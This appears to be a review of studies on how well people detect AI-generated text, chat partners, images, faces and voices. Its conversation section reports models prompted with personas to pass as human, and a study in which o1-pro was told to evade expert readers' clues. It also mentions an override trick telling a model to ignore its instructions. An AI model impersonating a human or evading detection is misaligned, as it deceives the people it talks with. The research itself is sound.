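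Removing poor answers can't explain much of the result. Even if every discarded answer had been a pure guess, putting them back would lower the average only to about 58%. With so little bias, 59% corresponds to a d' of roughly 0.5, which indicates a real but weak ability to recognise machine-generated text.

Accuracy in TURING depended on the genre and on the model that had written the text. Factual and highly structured texts were easier to classify than more complex genres. Participants could select reasons for their answers from a list, and they tended to link monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but giving reasons hardly affected accuracy. Practice improved accuracy by only 0.1% to 0.2% over the course of the task. Age had no effect, but other personal characteristics did. Two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time on the same kind of material, so here too people missed evidence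 in the text.

Factual writing may not always be easier to judge. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to place news articles on a scale from human to machine. Participants could not reliably distinguish human articles from machine-written ones, whichever of six language models had produced them. However, they made only 2,318 judgements, spread over the six models and human journalists. That leaves a few hundred per model at most, so the study could have missed a slight ability to recognise some models' articles. Clark and colleagues' results also suggest caution about genre, since stories were the easiest of their three genres to judge with GPT-2, but readers had no such advantage with GPT-3.

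One experiment found that longer texts were harder to judge, even though they contain more evidence. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, participants tried to tell people's answers to open-ended survey questions from a language model's. They were right 76% of the time, far more often than most readers of longer texts, but the odds of a correct judgement fell by 6.1% with each additional word.

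At that rate, eleven more words halve the odds that a reader is right, so a reader who is right 76% of the time about one answer would be right 61% of the time about an answer eleven words longer. This can't continue over a whole essay, because after another hundred words the reader would almost always be wrong. The finding applies only to short answers, and it may depend on how people fill in surveys. Many write a few hasty words, which are easy to recognise as human, while someone who writes a careful paragraph looks more like a machine. That difference would disappear in essays or reports, where everyone writes at length.

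### Conversation, and what a prompt can change

Detection ought to be easier in conversation, where people can ask questions, and it was in *Human or Not*, an online game in which players chatted briefly with a partner and then said whether it was a person or a language model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that players were right 68% of the time. They recognised 60% of the bots and 73% of the people, which gives a d' of about 0.87. They did better than the readers in TURING, though against older models.

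Chatting with a person and a machine at once should make the machine easier still to spot, as comparing pairs generally does. In earlier tests of this kind, people identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen found that people identified newer models less often, and that the rate depended a good deal on the prompt. They tested 126 students and then repeated the experiment with 158 people recruited online. The table shows the share of conversations in which participants mistook the AI system for the person. A lower figure means better detection, and guessing would give 50%.

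| AI system and instructions | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 with minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o with minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

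The persona was a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding it to the instructions doubled the rate at which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human. Even the minimal instructions told the model to convince its partner that it was human, so these figures don't apply to an ordinary chatbot that isn't trying to pass as human. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so it was close to a best case for the machine.

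Participants took even ELIZA, a program that follows simple rules, for the person in 23% of conversations, slightly more often than they did GPT-4o. Half of all the conversations contained eight messages or fewer, which gave participants little evidence to judge by. They might well have done better with more time or a greater incentive to be right, but the study can't show by how much.

Participants' accuracy also depended on what they said. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of them. Asking about human experiences or the weather was among the least effective approaches. Participants were most accurate when they used either of two approaches that few people tried, saying something strange to see how the other side would react or using a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything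 it had been told.

Afterwards, people gave reasons similar to those of Clark and colleagues' readers. They most often mentioned language style, such as a typing error, and many described only a gut feeling. The more accurate participants noticed how directly the other side handled questions, or that it didn't know something an AI would know. A model can be instructed to imitate ignorance too, but it has to do so consistently under questioning, which someone reading a finished text can't test.

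## Why do some readers do far better?

Some readers recognise text from language models nearly every time, although most people do little better than guess. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested five such readers on 300 news and magazine articles. The five were right 91% of the time on average, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

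The articles came in five batches of 60, half written by people and half by a language model. The human articles had appeared in eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. A model wrote a counterpart to each human article from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title, and wrote a paragraph explaining each answer. They received no training and never learned which answers were right.

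GPT-4o wrote the machine-generated articles in the first batch. Four people who did not use language models for writing had a hit rate of 56.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 52%. Five people who often used them for writing, whom the researchers call experts, had a hit rate of 92.7% and a false-alarm rate of 3% or 4%. These rates give a d' of about 0.1 for the non-experts and more than 3 for the experts. The paper's text and table give slightly different false-alarm rates (52.5% or 51.7% for the non-experts, 3.3% or 4.0% for the experts), but each gap amounts to a single judgement. The experts' individual scores support the 3.3%.

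### How the researchers found the experts

Part of this difference comes from the way the researchers chose the experts. They began with five people of varied backgrounds. Only one did well, a freelance editor who used language models every day. They then found ten similar freelancers who worked as editors or writers, frequently used language models and had edited their output. The ten first judged five difficult articles, each classified correctly by at most two of the original five people. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full batch, and the four who reached the required 90% accuracy joined the original editor. The researchers would have left out anyone who scored below 90% on the first batch, so none of the five experts could have had a lower score on it.

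The later batches are a fairer test, since the researchers kept all five experts however they scored.

| Source of the AI-made articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Lowest individual hit rate | Hit rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
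| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the experts' clues | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |

Across the four later batches, the experts averaged a hit rate of 85.5% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. They did worse than on the first batch but still far better than the ordinary readers in TURING, whose accuracy was 59%.

One expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, accounts for most of the decline. The copyeditor caught all of Claude's articles but only five of the 30 by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. The copyeditor took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. In the last batch, the copyeditor labeled every machine-written article as human. The other four experts still caught 95% of o1-pro's articles in the fourth batch and 92.5% in the fifth.

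The majority vote hides this failure because four good readers can outvote one bad one. Voting also helps when all the readers are good, if they make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 0.9% of the time, or two or three times in 300 articles. Russell and colleagues' experts relied on different clues. For example, one noticed that certain names were common in the models' writing, while another checked whether quotations sounded natural. The near-perfect vote is therefore about what we would expect from five good readers, and it greatly overstates how well any one of them would do alone.

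### Expert readers in nine languages

In a July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found similar skill in other languages. Their 19 annotators were students and researchers who worked with language models, and each judged texts in their native language. Over nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, they averaged 87.6%. They scored between 97% and 100% on every Chinese task and 100% on Russian news.

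The researchers wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they used conditions that favoured the annotators. In 17 of the 21 tasks, annotators chose between two texts, exactly one of which was human. In ten of the tasks, they also saw labelled examples first. Under the standard model, 87.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Only two tasks used single texts, and accuracy on those was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets.

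The tweets were short and in four dialects. Two thirds of them were machine-generated, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The annotator caught about 43% of the generated tweets and mistook about 36% of the human ones for machine-generated, which gives a d' of only 0.2. The annotator recognised only 15% of the tweets GPT-4o wrote in Levantine Arabic.

Accuracy was also close to chance, at 50.7%, on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, even though the annotator saw them in pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contain so much of it. But this result and the one for Arabic tweets each come from a single annotator, so another expert might have done better.

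### What experts notice

Like the people who judged online profiles for Jakesch and colleagues, the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study took unusual words and poor grammar as signs of AI. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, which caused many false alarms, presumably because journalists often write neutrally.

Experts look for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, including the pattern "not only ... but also" and the habit of listing exactly three things. They knew that faultless grammar is more typical of a machine. They also noticed larger features of an article, such as a cheerful conclusion that repeats earlier points, or quotes from several people in the same formal voice. When o1-pro's articles contained fewer stock words, the experts looked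 harder for signs of a human author. They pointed out, for example, that journalists repeat the word "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

Most of the experts missed some good clues. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one expert picked up on such names. Clues that usually work can also mislead. When experts mistook a human's article for a machine's, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

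Wang and colleagues' annotators described similar signs in other languages. Human texts contained more exact dates, places, figures and names, and varied more in length, structure and mood. Machine-generated texts were often vague and formulaic. In Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese, they also lacked the cultural and religious detail native readers expect, and sometimes contained a stray phrase in English or another language.

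One of the signs, formatting, may have made the test too easy. The generated texts often had bullet points and formatting symbols, while the human ones were mostly plain blocks of text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human texts may have lost their formatting when researchers collected and converted them. An annotator who used this difference would have scored well without noticing anything about the writing itself.

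### Whether the skill survives newer models

Experience with one model can carry over to another. Three of Russell and colleagues' experts had never used Claude but still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. A fourth, also new to Claude, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles as machine-generated. This expert relied more than the others on stock vocabulary and did not know which words Claude overused.

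The experts' hit rate hardly changed when Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that would deceive a reader who had the guide. Most of the experts still recognised these articles as machine-generated. For instance, o1-pro quoted real people instead of inventing them, but it used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

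Wang and colleagues' annotators had more trouble with a similar test. They wrote new prompts asking the models to avoid the faults they had found, then repeated the task on 13 of the 16 datasets, and their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. If all the tasks had used pairs, that would correspond to about 66% on single texts, not far above ordinary readers' scores. The new prompts made the texts more specific and less repetitive, but the models still did poorly with cultural detail and with varying length and structure.

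These studies tested models that are now about two years old, and some of the clues have faded. For example, *StoryScope* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. But its analysis could still distinguish AI-generated fiction from human fiction by narrative choices, even after the researchers removed differences in surface style.

Newer AI text evidently still contains usable evidence of its origin. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested language models and automatic detectors on more than 36,000 documents, and the best identified about 97% of the entirely AI-made texts. Many of the documents came from older collections, but accuracy was only slightly lower on stories published after the models were trained. The models' explanations listed much the same traits that earlier researchers had described. A skilled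 reader could presumably use those traits too, but nobody seems to have repeated the expert test with generators from 2026.

### Models trained on one author's books

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen material, makes AI writing harder to recognise than prompting does. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors. In one condition, the models received a prompt with 20 samples of the author's work. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

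In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), writers judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which and never judging their own work. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the model had only a prompt, but preferred the model's passage in 62% after fine-tuning. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

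Chakrabarty and colleagues asked the writers which passage was better, not which one a person had written, so this is only indirect evidence about detection. But it suggests that fine-tuning removes signs that trained readers respond to. With prompted models, the writers tended to dislike the passages Pangram rated most machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. This link largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

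Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". When the writers could compare each pair with the original author's passage, they judged the fine-tuned model's version closer in style 81% of the time. So they noticed a difference, although they may well have thought a person wrote the better imitation. In later interviews, several were shocked to learn that they had preferred a machine's work, and one had expected to be better at recognising it.

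One small, informal test did require a reader to tell human writing from a model's. The novelist Vauhini Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her own work. According to Lit Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, Mahajan, a fellow novelist who had known her and her writing for decades, could not tell her passages from the model's. Vara had chosen some passages because she thought they could pass for AI, which made the test harder than if she had picked them at random. Still, the result suggests that knowing an author's style well may not be enough when a model has learned the same style.

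### Experience or selection

Using language models may teach people to recognise their writing, or the researchers may have found people who were already good at it. The first explanation is plausible because regular users know that the text they request is machine-made, so they see thousands of correctly labelled examples, whereas people scrolling through social media see AI text without learning where it came from. This could explain why Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that smartphone and social media use did not predict accuracy among the 203 people they tested.

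Experience with writing or editing does not seem to be enough to do well. Three of the four non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study had jobs that involved writing or editing, but they had used language models a few times at most. The fourth worked in finance and used them every day, though not for writing. Perhaps people need experience with both writing and language models, but four people are too few to show it. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison, by Guo and colleagues (2023), in which frequent users of language models averaged more than 90% and people with little or no experience about 50%.

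There is also good evidence for selection. Six of the ten freelancers with the right background did not qualify as experts, although some may have been good readers who were unlucky with the five difficult articles. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, six experts judged answers from Reddit, and their accuracy ranged from 41% to 94%. Experience also can't explain why Chein, Martinez and Barone found that the only strong predictor of accuracy was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge.

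Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and participants' self-rated expertise. Self-rated expertise would then explain only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, and people can be experts in a subject without having any experience with language models.

Experience probably helps. Four of ten heavy users reached 90% accuracy on 60 articles, which someone guessing would almost never do, and their explanations referred to habits of particular models that a newcomer could hardly know. But Russell and colleagues' experts were the best of a small group, so their scores are weak evidence about the average person who writes with ChatGPT. If exposure makes the difference, it must take much more than the three practice passages in Clark and colleagues' study.

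## Can viewers tell generated images from photographs and art?

American adults recognise images from recent AI models less often than images from early ones. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that they identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

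Das describes 54% as close to chance. If 71% and 54% are hit rates, whether 54% is close to chance depends on how often the same people call real photographs AI-made. If they did so 30% of the time, d' would have dropped from about 1.1 to 0.6, which is still better than chance. If they did so half the time, d' would now be only 0.1.

Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, a smaller survey, measured both kinds of error. In September 2025, the market-research firm showed 301 American adults six real images and six generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conjointly reports that participants correctly identified about 52% of the AI images and 49% of the real ones, so d' was practically zero. Only 9% of participants got at least 70% of the images right, compared with about 7% expected from guessing.

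Yet people did very well on portraits from other models available in 2025. For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, some real photographs and the rest generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time. These are the participants who outperformed Claude Opus 4.8. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reanalyzed their answers and found they were right on 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's. More than 60% said they had looked for a painting-like quality, and a similar share said they had looked for odd texture.

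Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose the images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately used difficult cases, mixing real photographs with carefully selected Midjourney images. The 165 participants averaged 54%. The generator matters too, and images from newer ones aren't always harder to detect. Some of the lowest scores are for images from StyleGAN, a family of face generators several years older than ChatGPT-4o's image tool.

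### Why some generated faces seem more real than photographs

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates pictures, and the other classifies pictures as generated or real. The first network gradually learns to avoid the features that distinguish its pictures from real photographs, and people can also mistake the results for photographs. Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a picture that matches the user's written description.

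In 2022, Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to judge whether each of 128 faces was real or generated by StyleGAN2. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Another 223 people rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) recount in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* that White faces, especially men's, were the hardest to classify in the 2022 study.

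Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged White faces generated by StyleGAN2 to be human more often than photographs of real White people, an effect they named AI hyperrealism. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, give the average d' in that experiment as −0.49. A judge with that d' and no bias would be right only about 40% of the time. Individual participants ranged from about −2 to about 2, so some saw a large difference between the two kinds of face but usually mislabeled them, while others usually labeled them correctly.

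Miller and colleagues' explanation begins with StyleGAN2's training photographs, in which White faces are overrepresented. The White faces it generates are therefore more realistic than its faces of other groups. They also tend to be more typical. Psychologists describe typicality using face-space, an imaginary map on which similar faces lie close together, and StyleGAN2's White faces cluster near the centre, where typical faces lie, rather than towards the edge with distinctive ones.

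Viewers find the generated faces more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than real ones. But they take familiarity, regular proportions and smooth skin as signs of a real person. In these pictures, those qualities were more common in the generated faces, so viewers who applied this rule more carefully would have been wrong more often.

Sulimani and colleagues' memory test fits part of this explanation. Their 54 participants rated the attractiveness of 32 White faces, half of them generated, without knowing that a test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 74.8% of the time when both faces were real and 65.5% when both were generated, as we would expect if generated faces are less distinctive. When a pair contained one of each, participants chose the generated face about 80% of the time if it was the one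 they had seen before, and about 42% of the time if the real face was. Overall, they leaned towards the generated face, perhaps because it seemed more familiar.

However, the same participants could tell generated faces from photographs, correctly classifying about 65% of each, with no bias towards either answer. The researchers had cropped the faces to an oval, without hair or ears, and turned them grey, so participants couldn't rely on the backgrounds and accessories that gave away early AI portraits. Two thirds of participants mentioned skin texture and other surface details. They had already seen every face twice before this task, which may have made it easier. Still, the result shows that generated White faces don't always seem more real than photographs.

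Hyperrealism also disappeared with a more varied set of faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, including Black, East Asian, South Asian and White ones. Participants called real faces real more often than they called generated faces real. They also rated the real faces as less distinctive, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues found. A viewer who assumes that typical faces are real would do well on this set and badly on StyleGAN2's White faces.

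The way faces are paired can change how often people mistake generated ones for real. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) had participants compare real webcam photographs with ChatGPT-4o-generated faces that resembled poor webcam photographs. The two faces in a pair differed in race and gender in the first study, and Gauthier rearranged the same faces into matching pairs for the second. Most participants took the generated faces for real in both studies, but significantly more so in the second, and the effect was not limited to White faces. Gauthier suggests that matching the faces made the more polished look of the generated ones stand out, and that people took this polish as a sign of a real photograph.

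ChatGPT-4o was also one of the two generators whose portraits people readily recognised in the larger experiment. Those viewers compared its portraits with high-quality photographs, whereas Gauthier's viewers saw its imitations of bad photographs. The prompt can evidently change how human-made a picture seems, much as a persona changed how human GPT-4.5 seemed in conversation. The viewer's age matters too, as *When fakes feel real* found hyperrealism in both younger and older adults, but more of it in the older group.

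Recognising the person may not help viewers spot a generated image either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* examined ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities. The researchers expect the most famous people to be the easiest for the model to imitate, because its training data probably includes more photographs of them, but they have not yet tested this.

### People with a good eye for faces

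Super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, are slightly better than others at telling generated faces from real ones. Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with above-average face recognition in *Too good to be true*. Each person judged 200 White faces, half real and half generated, after the researchers removed pictures with obvious flaws. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%, according to Dolan (2026) in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*.

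The volunteers were a demanding comparison group. Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15 points, which puts ordinary people at about 42%, below chance and close to the 40% implied by Miller and colleagues' result. So the super-recognisers' main advantage may be that they avoid a mistake other people make.

To identify that mistake, the researchers placed every picture in face-space using neural networks trained to recognise identities. The generated faces were closer to the centre than the real ones. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognisers were to call it AI-made. The volunteers showed no such tendency; they relied more on age and often assumed that older-looking faces were real.

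Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but combining those of eight volunteers did not. Voting helped Russell and colleagues' expert readers, but it can't help a group whose members have almost no useful information or who all misread the same cue.

Skill at recognising faces is a poor guide to who will be good at spotting AI-generated ones. Super-recognisers outscored the volunteers by 0.55 standard deviations, so if their scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen volunteer only about 65% of the time. Some of the best scores came from people who were not super-recognisers. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, quotes Dunn suggesting that there may be a separate group of "super-AI-face-detectors".

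Chow and colleagues found that some people are consistently better than others at telling real faces from generated ones. Their test had 75 pairs of faces, each with one real face and one generated by StyleGAN. Participants saw each pair for 1.5 seconds and then chose the real face. When 100 of the 250 participants repeated the test a week later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that their relative performance matched perfectly. Luck alone would have given a correlation near zero.

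The best predictor of a person's score was general object recognition, the ability to tell similar things apart. The researchers measured it with made-up objects, so experience with a particular kind of object could not help. Face recognition ability did not clearly improve the prediction once they took general object recognition into account. Experience with AI did not predict accuracy, and neither did general intelligence in a second study with 250 new participants. In the experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone, by contrast, fluid intelligence was the only strong predictor. The results may differ because judging faces requires different skills from judging other kinds of content.

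Chow and colleagues' result need not conflict with Dunn and colleagues'. People who are good at recognising faces also tend to be good at recognising objects, so super-recognisers could owe some of their advantage to this more general ability. But object recognition leaves most of the differences in people's test scores unexplained. Its correlation with scores was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences. The researchers' estimates rise to between 14% and 23% after allowing for measurement error.

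In the second study, which left out some of the hardest pairs, participants averaged 64.6%. Another 51 people took the same version with no time limit and averaged 73%, though the same pairs remained difficult. Chow and colleagues had selected pairs on which people differed reliably, and used an early version of StyleGAN because nearly everyone might score close to chance with a newer generator, so their averages are a poor measure of how convincing AI faces are in general. Gauthier's later studies with ChatGPT-4o suggest that object recognition ability also matters for newer pictures. Most participants could see a difference between the two kinds of face, and those who were better at recognizing objects were more likely to work out which kind was AI-generated.

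Chow and colleagues also looked for the cues behind these judgements. They had ChatGPT-4o rate how strongly features such as skin, lighting, hair and background suggested that each face was real or generated, then compared the ratings with people's accuracy. Features of the real faces mostly helped people judge correctly, while features of the generated faces mostly misled them. People with weak object recognition seemed to depend more on obvious cues, whether useful or misleading, but the difference was not significant for any single cue. A language model's ratings may not reflect what human viewers notice.

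### Landscapes, buildings and rooms

In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 104 German-speaking adults judged 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors in April 2025. The pictures showed no people, so participants had no faces or hands to inspect. Half were real photographs from free image libraries, and five generators made five each of the rest. Participants recognised 63.7% of the generated pictures overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a Black Forest Labs model. The average for the other four generators was therefore about 72%.

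The 29% is based on only five pictures, which the researchers had selected, so it may not be typical of the model. But participants did call these five real 71% of the time. The researchers had asked all the generators for realistic styles such as "high-resolution photography". They also ended some prompts with an invented digital-camera file name to encourage a photographic look.

Older participants were less likely to recognise the generated pictures. Experience with AI tools, photo editing or media work made no significant difference. In 511 optional explanations of their answers, participants mentioned impossible geometry, unrealistic lighting and objects that made no sense. But for newer generators, many could say only that a picture seemed "too perfect" or slightly uncanny.

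Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz tested people on a broader range of pictures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people around the world and found that 62% were correct. Players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. They chose to take an AI quiz, so they may not be typical viewers.

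Other studies disagree about whether faces or landscapes are easier. In Cooke and colleagues' survey, people correctly judged 46.6% of the images of faces and 54.4% of the landscapes. A study of 50 people by Lu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, with about 65% correct for images of people and 56.5% for landscapes. Different generators could explain this, since a specialised face generator such as StyleGAN may make better faces than a general-purpose one.

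Hullman, Groh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger online experiment, in which 50,444 people judged 450 images from diffusion models and 149 real photographs. The pictures included single portraits, full-length figures and groups. People correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d' of about 1.35. That is more than twice the Microsoft players' d', which would be 0.6 if their 62% accuracy was unbiased.

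Researchers found that viewers' accuracy depended on how complex the scenes were, what kinds of flaws the images contained, how long viewers could look at them, and whether a person had selected them.

### Paintings and illustrations

Paintings lack one of the main clues that help people spot generated photographs, because painters are free to ignore anatomy, perspective and lighting. People shown six pairs of paintings were right 54.9% of the time, which would correspond to only about 53.5% on single paintings under the standard signal detection model.

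Art students did somewhat better in a small study. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) showed 33 high school students in visual arts courses six works by people and six by AI, one at a time. They judged 59.8% of the works correctly. They called exactly half of the AI works AI-made, which Razak describes as equivalent to random guessing, but they said the same of only about 30% of the human works. These two rates give a d' of about 0.5, a weak ability to tell AI works from human ones, similar to that of TURING's readers with text.

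The study used only 12 works and students from one kind of course, so it can't show whether art training helps. The students looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth surfaces, but Razak found both cues unreliable for high-quality AI images. The students also rated the AI-made works as less creative. Razak attributes this largely to what they believed about a work's source, since they also gave lower ratings to human works they mistook for AI.

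### Why advice about hands, teeth and earrings stopped working

Early generators made mistakes that anyone could see once they knew where to look. Gilbert lists distorted teeth, glasses that merged with the face, ears that did not attach properly and backgrounds that ran into hair or skin. Chow and colleagues add eyes of different colours. People were also advised to check hands and earrings, because the generators were good at local detail such as skin but worse at making separate parts fit together. A hand needs the right number of fingers in a possible position, and earrings usually have to match.

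Developers have since removed many of these faults. *What you see is not what you get anymore* notes that OpenAI's 4o image model could already produce readable text and correct shadows and reflections in 2025. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) says that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared. People who publish generated pictures can also discard any with such faults, as the researchers did before several of the tests described here.

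A visible flaw can still be good evidence that a picture is AI-made, but the lack of one is now only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose half the portraits someone sees are AI-made and real ones never have the flaw. If 60% of the AI-made portraits had it, a portrait without it would have a 29% chance of being AI-made. If only 5% had it, the chance would be 49%, almost the same as the 50% chance before the viewer looked. These percentages are invented, but they show how the once-useful advice to look for flaws can leave people falsely reassured.

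Advice to look for faces that are too perfect has other problems. Faces vary in how average and symmetrical they are, and some real people have unusually regular ones. Photographers also retouch portraits, so a viewer who distrusts smooth skin will mistake many real photographs for generated images. Even the super-recognisers, who made some use of averageness, were wrong about more than two faces in five. The cue also fails if whoever makes the picture asks for imperfections, as Gauthier did with the webcam portraits.

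## Can people tell generated voices, music and video from recordings?

A cloned voice can sound artificial, which anyone might notice, or sound like the wrong person, which only someone who knows the real speaker can notice. Either flaw is harder to notice on a phone call, because nobody has told the listener to be suspicious. Researchers have mostly tested whether people notice that a voice is artificial, although a fraudster who imitates a relative mainly needs to sound like the right person.

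### Synthetic voices and cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both abilities with the same collection of voices. They used recordings of 220 Americans to clone each voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, a d' of about 0.7.

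Another 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were AI-generated. The typical listener answered "same person" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, for 83% of pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same voice, and for only 11% of pairs that combined a speaker with the most similar other human voice in the collection. The listeners were presumably strangers to the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds, so the result can't show how often parents would accept a clone of their own child's voice.

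Listeners caught 73% of the fakes in an earlier experiment, reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023). But that experiment used older software and, as Barrington and colleagues point out, only one English speaker and one Mandarin speaker.

Newer clones did better in three experiments reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used recordings of 40 people, ElevenLabs clones of the same 40, and 40 "generic" AI voices that did not imitate any particular person. Each voice read one sentence. Each experiment had a different group of 50 British listeners.

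| Voices in the experiment | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners recognised many of the generic voices as generated but could barely tell the clones from real people, with an average d' of 0.10 in the second experiment and 0.13 in the third. (For the generic voices in the third experiment, the paper gives a d' of 2.93, but the rates in the table imply about 0.9.) The clones did not seem more human than the real voices, so they did not show the hyperrealism that Miller and colleagues found in StyleGAN2's White faces.

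All three experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners called them human 81% of the time when the generated voices were generic and 62% of the time when the generated voices were clones. The more convincing fakes evidently made listeners doubt the real recordings. The rate at which listeners mistake real voices for fakes in one experiment therefore may not apply where the fakes are better or worse.

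Lavan and colleagues' listeners probably did worse than Barrington and colleagues' because the two teams prepared their recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and edited out breaths, clicks and background noise, reasoning that a forger would also clean up a fake. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech, and in a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for spontaneous clips and 57% for read ones. The six recordings that every listener classified correctly in their main experiment were all real, and five were spontaneous. They contained mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". The cloned speech was generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out such hesitations.

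### Scam calls

A forger can write hesitations into the script. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) did this in the openings of four scam calls, about a bank, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two AI voices from the company Play.ht read them, sometimes calmly and sometimes urgently. The 22 listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure". Their average d', a measure of how well they told the AI voices from the human ones, was about zero.

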